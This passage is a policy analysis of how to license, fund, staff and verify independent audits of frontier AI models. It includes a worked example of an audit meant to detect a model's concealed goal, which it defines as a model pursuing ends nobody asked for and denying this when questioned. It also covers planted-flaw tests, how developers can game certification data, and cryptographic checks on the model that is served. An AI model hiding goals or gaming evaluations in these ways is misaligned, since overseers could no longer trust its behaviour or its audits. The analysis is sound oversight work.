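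A register gives the state a list of auditors and, if the rules allow it, a way to penalise bad ones by striking them off, but it doesn't show that anyone on it is competent. A licence adds a test that auditors must pass before they can start work. An early draft of the wider federal plan behind the FRONTIER Act proposed licensing. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a system in which the director of the government's AI testing centre would license and oversee "independent verification organizations".

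Anthropic's draft bill, by contrast, would not require evaluators to hold a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October, after Anthropic had been circulating it in Congress. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

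There are reasonable arguments against licensing auditors. Few people can audit a model's internals, and some of the best of them work in small research groups that might not have the time or money to qualify. An exam written in 2027 could test methods that researchers have abandoned by 2028. A government that disliked an auditor's findings could also threaten to revoke its licence. But without a licence or a register, the developer alone decides who is qualified, and nobody can bar an auditor that repeatedly clears flawed models.

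Evidence from security testing suggests that licensing auditors helps a little. Three of the four approved payment-card scanners detected more flaws than either unapproved one, and the fourth tied with the better of the two, but all four certified a shop with serious flaws. A licensing body would therefore have to keep testing auditors after admitting them. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the report by Brundage and colleagues, proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the body that inspects American financial auditors. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards.

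### What evaluators count as independence

While legislators left independence largely undefined, the evaluators wrote definitions of their own. On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell as well as staff of several evaluators. They ask for at least the following:

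- Developers don't own or govern the evaluator, have no other significant business with it, and pay it nothing that depends on its findings. The evaluator has full editorial control and discloses its conflicts.
- Each developer takes in several evaluators with different expertise, and lets them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators can describe their methods, access and terms, and speak to the company's board without a filter. The developer gets a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect things like trade secrets, privacy and security.
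- Developers don't retaliate against an unflattering conclusion, and evaluators have funding that would survive one.
- Evaluators have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff.

Accenture would fail the first condition because of its large commercial partnership with Anthropic. Under Anthropic's looser definition, an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm as large as Accenture can plausibly meet that test, since Anthropic accounts for only part of its business. The two definitions differ on whether a profitable side business compromises an auditor that could survive without it. The mixed results on consulting income in financial auditing don't settle the question.

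Many of the letter's signatories also had something to gain, since they work for nonprofits and small specialist firms, which meet its first condition more easily than a large consulting firm does. Desai's remedy, accreditation, would favour established assurance firms. Each group has proposed rules that its own members can most easily meet, so a commissioner should judge each rule on its merits and borrow from both.

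The forum has also published a longer standard called AEF-1. An evaluator completes a checklist on its access, independence and conflicts of interest, and publishes the answers with its report. The letter cites METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio as early adopters.

### Bak-Coleman's objections to AEF-1

After Bak-Coleman criticised the evaluators' ties to the AI industry in November, people involved in the forum cited AEF-1 as evidence that they took independence seriously. On 3 December, Bak-Coleman (2026) replied in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard has large gaps.

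The checklist includes a question about whether any staff on an evaluation "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. Someone who left the developer last month can truthfully answer no, and so can someone who is negotiating to join it. Bak-Coleman gives an example of each. A researcher who had left OpenAI worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and the earlier job isn't mentioned in the report's checklist. Another evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic while working on an assessment of the company, and the answer on the checklist was still "No".

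For the second example, Bak-Coleman links to the disclosures in METR's own report, so METR seems to have revealed the job talks although the checklist didn't require it. METR deserves credit for this, but the standard should not depend on the evaluator's candour. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats any competing interest from the 48 months before submission as relevant. AEF-1 could ask about the same period and add a question about job offers, which would take evaluators a few minutes to answer.

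AEF-1 bars the developer under evaluation from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator, but doesn't expressly rule out control by a rival developer. Bak-Coleman notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and that Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Nothing public shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire. A rival's stake could also bias an auditor towards false alarms, which a rule aimed only at the audited company would miss. Two American heart associations let experts with such ties join a discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. An audit team could similarly exclude analysts with ties to a rival from deciding the final verdict.

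Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't address the leverage developers have through future access, and that it allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Donors' stakes are fairly easy to fix, because an evaluator could refuse large gifts from anyone who won't declare them. Future access is much harder, because an evaluator will still hope to be invited back even if it discloses that hope. The forum's letter asks for protection against retaliation, but a developer that doesn't renew an agreement can always give another reason. This pressure would go away only if someone other than the developer decided which evaluators return.

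The standard includes a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, and an honest evaluator could report a job offer under it. But Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question on the checklist would prompt the evaluator to do so. The forum has never presented AEF-1 as complete. In its September letter, it calls for conditions like these to become more standardised and enforced, and adds that "far more work will be necessary".

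### How much an audit takes on trust

Even a fully independent auditor may have to take the developer's word for many things, such as which model it is examining or whether the training records are complete. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much an audit relied on such claims.

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. At this level, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader examination of the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for frontier models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for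 the leading developers.

The levels would help a buyer distinguish a week of supervised testing from months inside the company, but they don't measure how good the auditor's tools are. If an audit reaches AAL-2 with tools that find 22% of hidden behaviours, as the AuditBench agent did on the hardest models, the auditor may have excellent grounds for believing the company and still miss nearly four in five of those behaviours. A report should therefore give both the assurance level and the team's record of finding planted flaws.

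Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. This matters for annual audits because the developer may replace the model between reports. If a company publishes a report each January and relies on it until the next one, the report is six months old on average when somebody reads it. A probe's result on one version of a model is only weak evidence about a version that has been trained further.

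The report's safeguards for independence would fill some of AEF-1's gaps. It recommends compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. It also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that don't depend on the audited company. Several of the report's contributors work at Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and UL Solutions, which could all get more work if developers adopted its recommendations.

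Waiting periods would make auditors harder to find in such a small field. *Trust but Verify* discloses that, by the time it appeared, one of its writers had joined Anthropic, one of its advisers had joined OpenAI, and two more writers had gone to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. A two-year wait might keep such people out of auditing when developers have just promised to hire auditors within weeks. A shorter wait that applied only to audits of the former employer would exclude fewer of them.

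### Five sources of money

When a developer pays its own auditor, the audit can start immediately, and the company that creates the risk bears the cost. This arrangement also creates the most direct conflict of interest, because the developer can reward a lenient auditor with more work, even if it pays a fixed fee in advance.

In a pooled levy, every developer pays into a fund, and the fund pays the auditors. The sums would be modest. If the six signatories of the accord each paid $10 million a year, the fund would receive $60 million a year. If the levy was compulsory, no single company could cut off an auditor's income. In a voluntary pool with equal shares, a company that left would take away a sixth of the money. Developers would also share an interest in cheap, lenient audits, so they might jointly press for a small levy or a sympathetic board. The recent cuts to the PCAOB's budget show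 that even a compulsory levy doesn't protect an overseer from politicians.

Government assessors don't need fees from developers and can have legal powers that private auditors lack. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed framework for governing frontier AI, argues that because there are only about five leading developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a private audit industry built from scratch. It also warns that the framework's main requirement, a government evaluation before release, would be only as strong as the agency's capacity. The agency couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline.

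The American testing centre is in a poor position to take on this work. The centre, part of the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to a November Associated Press report, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). That is less than $1.7 million for each of the six signatories. The centre has no permanent leader, after one director lost the job within days in April and the next resigned within months. The June draft would have given the centre's director the power to license auditors. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform.

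Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that CAISSI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report in October that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House. Critics fear political staff could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think the move could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding, but outsiders could not tell if the centre published nothing.

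The White House has also kept its framework for evaluating models private. Fortune (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations as saying that the country "can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The government may have security reasons for withholding parts of the framework, but a government that promotes its country's AI companies while judging their products has a conflict of interest of its own. A private auditor's published report would be a useful check on the government's judgments.

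An insurer that covers damage caused by a model has good reason to pay for an accurate audit, because it loses money if the audit misses a flaw. But its losses are capped at the policy limit. Suppose a flaw has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, and the policy pays at most $100 million. The expected damage is $10 million a year, but the insurer's share is only $100,000, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on finding the flaw. Insurers may also exclude the worst risks. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle which AI risks insurers may exclude, and to require developers that sell to the state to have explicit cover. Insurance probably works better for frequent, moderate losses than for the concealed goals that most worry interpretability researchers.

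Philanthropists can pay for work that no developer would fund, such as repeating a published audit or testing the auditors themselves. They can also support an evaluator that has just offended the only developer giving it access. But donors have their own views on AI and sometimes own shares in the companies that build it. They can also end a grant as easily as a developer can end a contract, so an evaluator with one large donor may become as dependent on that donor as it was on a developer.

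Who pays for an audit probably matters less if the payer doesn't also choose the auditor, as factory inspection records suggest. A developer could therefore keep paying while someone else chooses the auditor. Once California's register lists enough qualified auditors, a state agency could pick one from it at random.

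## A worked example: commissioning, scoping and checking one audit

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model and wants customers and insurers to believe that the model has no concealed goal. A pooled fund, financed by all the large developers, commissions an audit and gives six auditors twelve weeks and $1.5 million. These figures are illustrative, as are all others in the example without a named source. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an engagement with limited access costs $300,000 to $600,000, and that a deeper one lasting several months costs $1 million or more.

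No such fund exists yet. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes one, and suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gather the first contributions. That would put the companies facing audits in charge of the fund, so in this example a board of customers, insurers and outside scientists controls it instead.

The board first has to define the term "concealed goal". In this contract, a model has one if it acts to bring about something that neither its users nor its developer asked for, and hides or denies this when questioned. A model that merely makes mistakes or openly refuses an instruction doesn't qualify.

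The audit covers the release candidate, four earlier checkpoints, and a copy without the final safety training. It also covers the instructions, filters and tools that the developer will add to the finished product. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be right about the model it examined and still mislead readers about the company, which may also run internal research models and versions built for particular customers. The fund can't afford to examine all of these, so the report has to list the ones the audit left out.

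### What a clean report is worth

Suppose 10% of models like this one have a concealed goal. Suppose also that the auditor finds 70% of these goals, reports 80% of those it finds, and raises a false alarm on 5% of models without one.

Out of 1,000 models, 100 have a concealed goal. The auditor discovers 70 of these goals and reports 56, so 44 flawed models get a clean report. Of the 900 sound models, 45 get a false alarm and 855 a clean report. The chance that a model with a clean report has a concealed goal is therefore

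44/(44 + 855) ≈ 4.9%.

If the auditor reported everything it discovered, only 30 flawed models would get a clean report, and the chance that a model with a clean report is flawed would fall to 30/(30 + 855), or about 3.4%. The benefit of full reporting depends on how much the auditor discovers.

| Share of concealed goals discovered | Chance of a goal after a clean report, if the auditor reports 80% of discoveries | Chance if it reports them all |
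|---|---|---|
| 22% | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| 50% | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| 70% | 4.9% | 3.4% |
| 95% | 2.7% | 0.6% |

Full reporting barely reduces the remaining risk when the discovery rate is 22%, the AuditBench agent's rate on the hardest models, but it removes more than three quarters of that risk when the rate is 95%. A fund that can afford only one improvement should therefore pay for better tools while the discovery rate is low, and for better protection against suppression of findings once it is high.

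A clean report from this auditor multiplies the odds of a concealed goal by 0.44/0.95, or about 0.46, whatever probability the reader started with. A reader who started at 1% should end at about 0.5%, and one who started at 30% should end at about 17%. Nobody knows whether 10% is the right starting point, so the report can include the auditor's estimated error rates for readers to apply to their own starting probabilities.

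On the same figures, the auditor reports a concealed goal in 101 of the 1,000 models, and 45 of those reports are wrong, so alarms should be treated with caution. If a second team with the same error rates independently examined all 101 models, it would confirm about 31 of the real goals and two of the false ones. A confirmed report would be right about 93% of the time, but the second team would miss about 25 of the 56 real goals. Under the contract, a first alarm should therefore be a reason to investigate before release, and an alarm that the second team doesn't confirm should count as unresolved.

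### Qualifying the auditors

The fund can estimate an auditor's error rates by testing it on models with planted flaws. Suppose that an auditor examines 14 such models and finds every flaw. If its true detection rate were 80%, it would do this well with a probability of only

0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044.

That is below the usual 5% significance level, so the fund can conclude that the auditor's rate on flaws of this kind is above 80%.

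A single miss makes the conclusion much weaker. An auditor with an 80% detection rate finds at least 13 of 14 flaws about 20% of the time, so a score of 13 shows only that the rate is above about 70%. To allow one miss and still show a rate above 80%, the fund would need 22 models. But requiring a perfect score is harsh, because an auditor that detects 90% of flaws has only a 23% chance of finding all 14. The auditor in this example, with its 70% rate, would almost certainly fail. A fund short of candidates might accept 11 out of 14, which shows a rate above 50%.

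The test also needs sound models to measure false alarms. Clearing 14 out of 14 sound models shows that the false-alarm rate is below 20%. Showing that it is below 5% would require clearing 59 out of 59.

These calculations treat the 14 flaws as separate, equally difficult trials. If the fund planted them all in the same way, a perfect score might only show that the auditor is good at finding flaws planted that way.

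Suppose each model costs $20,000 to train and check. Fourteen flawed and 14 sound models would cost $560,000, which the fund can spread over every auditor it tests. Testing each auditor would also take a team of six one day per model, which at $25,000 a day comes to $700,000, nearly half the price of the audit. The auditor might also find more in a full twelve-week audit than in one day.

The models have to stay secret. Sheshadri and colleagues released theirs publicly, which helps research but lets any auditor practise on them. Someone who has taken the fund's test may also later work for another auditor. The fund should therefore keep the models on its own machines, hold some in reserve and replace used ones.

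### Making suppression unprofitable

A skilled auditor may still bury a finding. In the earlier example of DeAngelo's model, the auditor's future profit from one client was worth 45.5, on a scale where a year's audit costs 100. Suppose that the fund back-checks one audit in ten, as the Gujarat researchers did with pollution readings, and that a back-check always exposes a suppressed finding. Suppression then stops being profitable if

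0.1 × penalty > 45.5,

so the penalty must exceed 455. If an audit costs $1.5 million, that is about $6.8 million.

Real back-checks are imperfect. The second team may miss the flaw too, and even if it finds the flaw, the fund may be unable to show that the first auditor knew about it. The condition then becomes

penalty > *V*/(*q* × *s* × *b*),

where *V* is the future profit at stake, *q* the chance of a back-check, *s* the chance that the second team finds the flaw, and *b* the chance that the fund can then prove suppression. With *q* = 0.1, *s* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.5, the penalty must exceed 1,300, or $19.5 million. Few research organisations could pay that, and a fine beyond an auditor's means deters no more than one that would bankrupt it.

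Large penalties also frighten honest auditors. Suppose the fund wrongly blames the first auditor 20% of the time when a second team contradicts an honest clean report. With the error rates above, an honest auditor would face an expected penalty of about 1.7 per audit, more than a third of the 4.5 a year it earned from an established client. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors with little capital may turn down the riskiest systems if they fear being sued, and suggest legal protection for auditors who follow good practice.

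More frequent checks are a better solution. If the fund back-checked half of all audits, the required penalty would fall from 1,300 to 260. If the fund then barred an auditor with four equally valuable clients from future work, the auditor would lose profits worth 182, and a fine of 78, about $1.2 million, would cover the rest. The fund can also raise *b* by keeping records that show what the auditor knew.

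### Checking that everyone examined the same model

A back-check is of little use if the second team examines a different model, and users gain little from an audit if the developer deploys a model other than the one audited. A cryptographic hash helps with both problems. It turns a file of any size into a short string of characters that serves as the file's fingerprint. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same one. The auditor computes and publishes the fingerprint of the weights, and the second team computes it again before starting work.

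Both teams would work in a secure room at the developer's offices. Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders can use activations and gradients to reverse-engineer parts of a model, and that working on-site reduces this risk. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, also preferred on-site work, but thought legal and political obstacles made it unfeasible for now unless companies volunteered. Some companies have now volunteered. The protocols for OpenAI's pilot include a secure on-site environment, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR's team equipment and workspace.

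A developer that supplies the auditor's computers might be able to watch the tests. Brundage and colleagues say a secure environment should prevent both this and leaks. In this example, the fund therefore supplies the workstations, and the developer inspects only what leaves the room. But the model still runs on the developer's servers, so the auditor should assume that any prompt it has used could be visible to the developer.

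The workstations log each experiment, including the model's fingerprint, the code, prompts, settings and results, so a second team can repeat it. Each entry contains the fingerprint of the one before it, so altering or deleting an old entry would break the chain. The auditor sends the latest fingerprint to the fund every evening, which prevents anyone from rebuilding the whole log later without being detected. If the log contains strong evidence of a concealed goal that the auditor left out of the report, the fund has good grounds for alleging suppression. The log won't show an experiment that the auditor avoided for fear of the answer, so the fund should also compare the log with the agreed test plan.

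It is harder to show that the public is using the audited model. Users can't compute the fingerprint of weights on a distant server, and *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) notes that tests of a model's behaviour can't verify which model is being served. The fund could send an inspector to fingerprint the weights on randomly chosen servers, but the developer could change the weights after the visit.

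Secure hardware gives more continuous evidence. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran audits inside a protected part of a processor that even the machine's operator can't read, so the developer never sees the test questions and the auditor never sees the weights. The hardware signs a statement linking the fingerprints of the model, the test code and the test data to the result. It can later sign each reply to show that the audited model produced it.

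Schnabl and colleagues' prototype used a compressed model with eight billion parameters and cost 21.7 times as much as running a model on an ordinary graphics processor. They expect better hardware to reduce this to about five times. Everyone still has to trust the hardware's manufacturer. The system runs code fixed in advance and returns a single combined result, so it suits the final tests of a stated claim better than an open-ended search for a concealed goal.

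Mathematical proofs avoid the need to trust the hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, which lets a developer commit to one model and then prove that a particular reply came from it. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the commitment takes about 39 minutes and then covers roughly 16 million requests. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and a user can check it in about 17 seconds. But producing proofs takes about 72 to 94 times as much computing per graphics processor as running the model normally.

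Proving every reply would therefore be very expensive, but proving one in 1,000 would add only about 7% to 9% to the computing bill. The developer must not know in advance which replies it will have to prove, or it could use the audited model only for those. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a system in which the server commits to a record of its calculations with every reply, and auditors later choose which replies to check. If a developer used a different model for 1% of replies, a random check of 300 would catch it about 95% of the time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks only small random parts of each calculation, which cuts proof time from minutes to milliseconds.

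Even perfect proof that the weights match doesn't guarantee that the model will behave in use as it did in the audit. The same weights can behave differently with new instructions, tools or filters, so the auditor should fingerprint those too. A developer can also prepare a model for a particular test. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) built models that scored over 99% on the audit's data and, unchanged, under 30% on new data of the same kind. The developer had known the audit's data beforehand and designed the training data around it. Six of the nine published certification schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable.

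As a remedy, Luck and colleagues propose testing on data independent of both the model and its training data. In this example, the developer must submit the fingerprint before the auditor draws the prompts for its final tests, and the auditor never reuses those prompts. Two teams will then be discussing the same model, though they may still disagree about what a feature means.

### Draft terms

The contract could use the following terms. The time limits are illustrative.

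| Subject | Draft term |
|---|---|
| Selection | The fund draws the auditor at random from those that have qualified and have no disqualifying ties to the developer or its rivals. It pays a fixed fee whatever the result. The developer may reject individual staff only for stated security reasons or conflicts of interest, and the auditor publishes the number rejected. |
| Scope | The developer proposes the scope and the fund approves it. The auditor may follow evidence beyond it after telling the fund. The report lists every model and product setting left out. |
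| Access | The auditor may run, alter and fine-tune the model on site, search the training data, and speak privately to any employee who agrees. It works on checkpoints for eight weeks and on the fingerprinted release candidate for four. The report lists every refused request. |
| Publication | The auditor publishes a summary 30 days after sending the developer its draft, whatever the result. It may wait up to 90 days if attackers could use a finding. The fund and the developer's board receive the full report. |
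| Redaction | The developer has 14 days to correct errors and request the removal of trade secrets, personal data or security details. It may not remove a conclusion. The auditor marks every removal and explains how it weakens the evidence. |
| Disputes | An arbitrator whom both sides chose before the audit decides within ten days. Until then, the auditor may publish its conclusions but must withhold the disputed details. |

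The last term matters because the side that the default favors can gain by delaying. A developer would have a reason to dispute every page if nothing could be published until the arbitrator ruled. But an auditor who could publish everything in the meantime could expose a trade secret before anyone had considered the developer's objection.

A developer that refuses access to some material could hope for a clean report based on the rest. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions from refusals the developer can't justify, as financial auditors do. In this example, an auditor who is refused access to the training data might decline to give an overall verdict.

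Some of these terms go further than current agreements. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce leaves unresolved disputes to a board committee rather than an outside arbitrator. Both companies might also insist on choosing their own evaluators. The fund could publish a company's refusal, but only customers, insurers or a law could penalize the company for it.

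### Cost, delay, leaks and scarce experts

At $1.5 million each, 1,000 audits would cost $1.5 billion and report 56 real concealed goals, or about $27 million per goal. If only 1% of models had such a goal, the cost per goal would be about $270 million. Audits are worth that much only if some of these goals could cause great damage. The fund could save money by starting with a cheaper behavioural audit and paying for the full version only for the most capable models.

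Delaying the release could cost the developer more than the audit fee. If the new model would earn an extra $1 billion a year, holding it back for four weeks would cost about $77 million. Running the audit's last four weeks alongside the developer's own final tests would avoid some or all of that loss. But if the developer retrains the model during those weeks, its fingerprint changes and the auditor has to repeat at least the final tests. A developer under pressure from rivals may then be reluctant to retrain the model to fix a small problem.

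Developers can also point out that each auditor gives thieves another target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to the account it uses for public models, and that in May they probed its systems but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but considers both incidents near misses. Working on-site leaves less for thieves to find on the auditor's computers, but staff could still leak what they learn, so the contract needs penalties for leaks. Tlaie and Farrell caution that such terms must not weaken protection for whistleblowers.

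The shortage of experts is harder to overcome, because the design needs several independent teams. Suppose four auditors qualify, but one has a conflict of interest and another is busy. The fund then draws one of the remaining two, and the other has to do the back-check. Each knows the other will check its work next time, which gives both a reason to be lenient.

Brundage and colleagues suggest recruiting academic researchers, and giving former employees of AI companies narrow technical tasks instead of leading roles. Academics could do many of the back-checks, since repeating logged experiments takes less time and originality than searching for unknown goals. A strict qualifying test would make the shortage worse, but a lenient one would admit auditors whose clean reports provide little evidence. Until more teams qualify, the fund might do better to commission two thorough audits a year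 than ten hurried ones.
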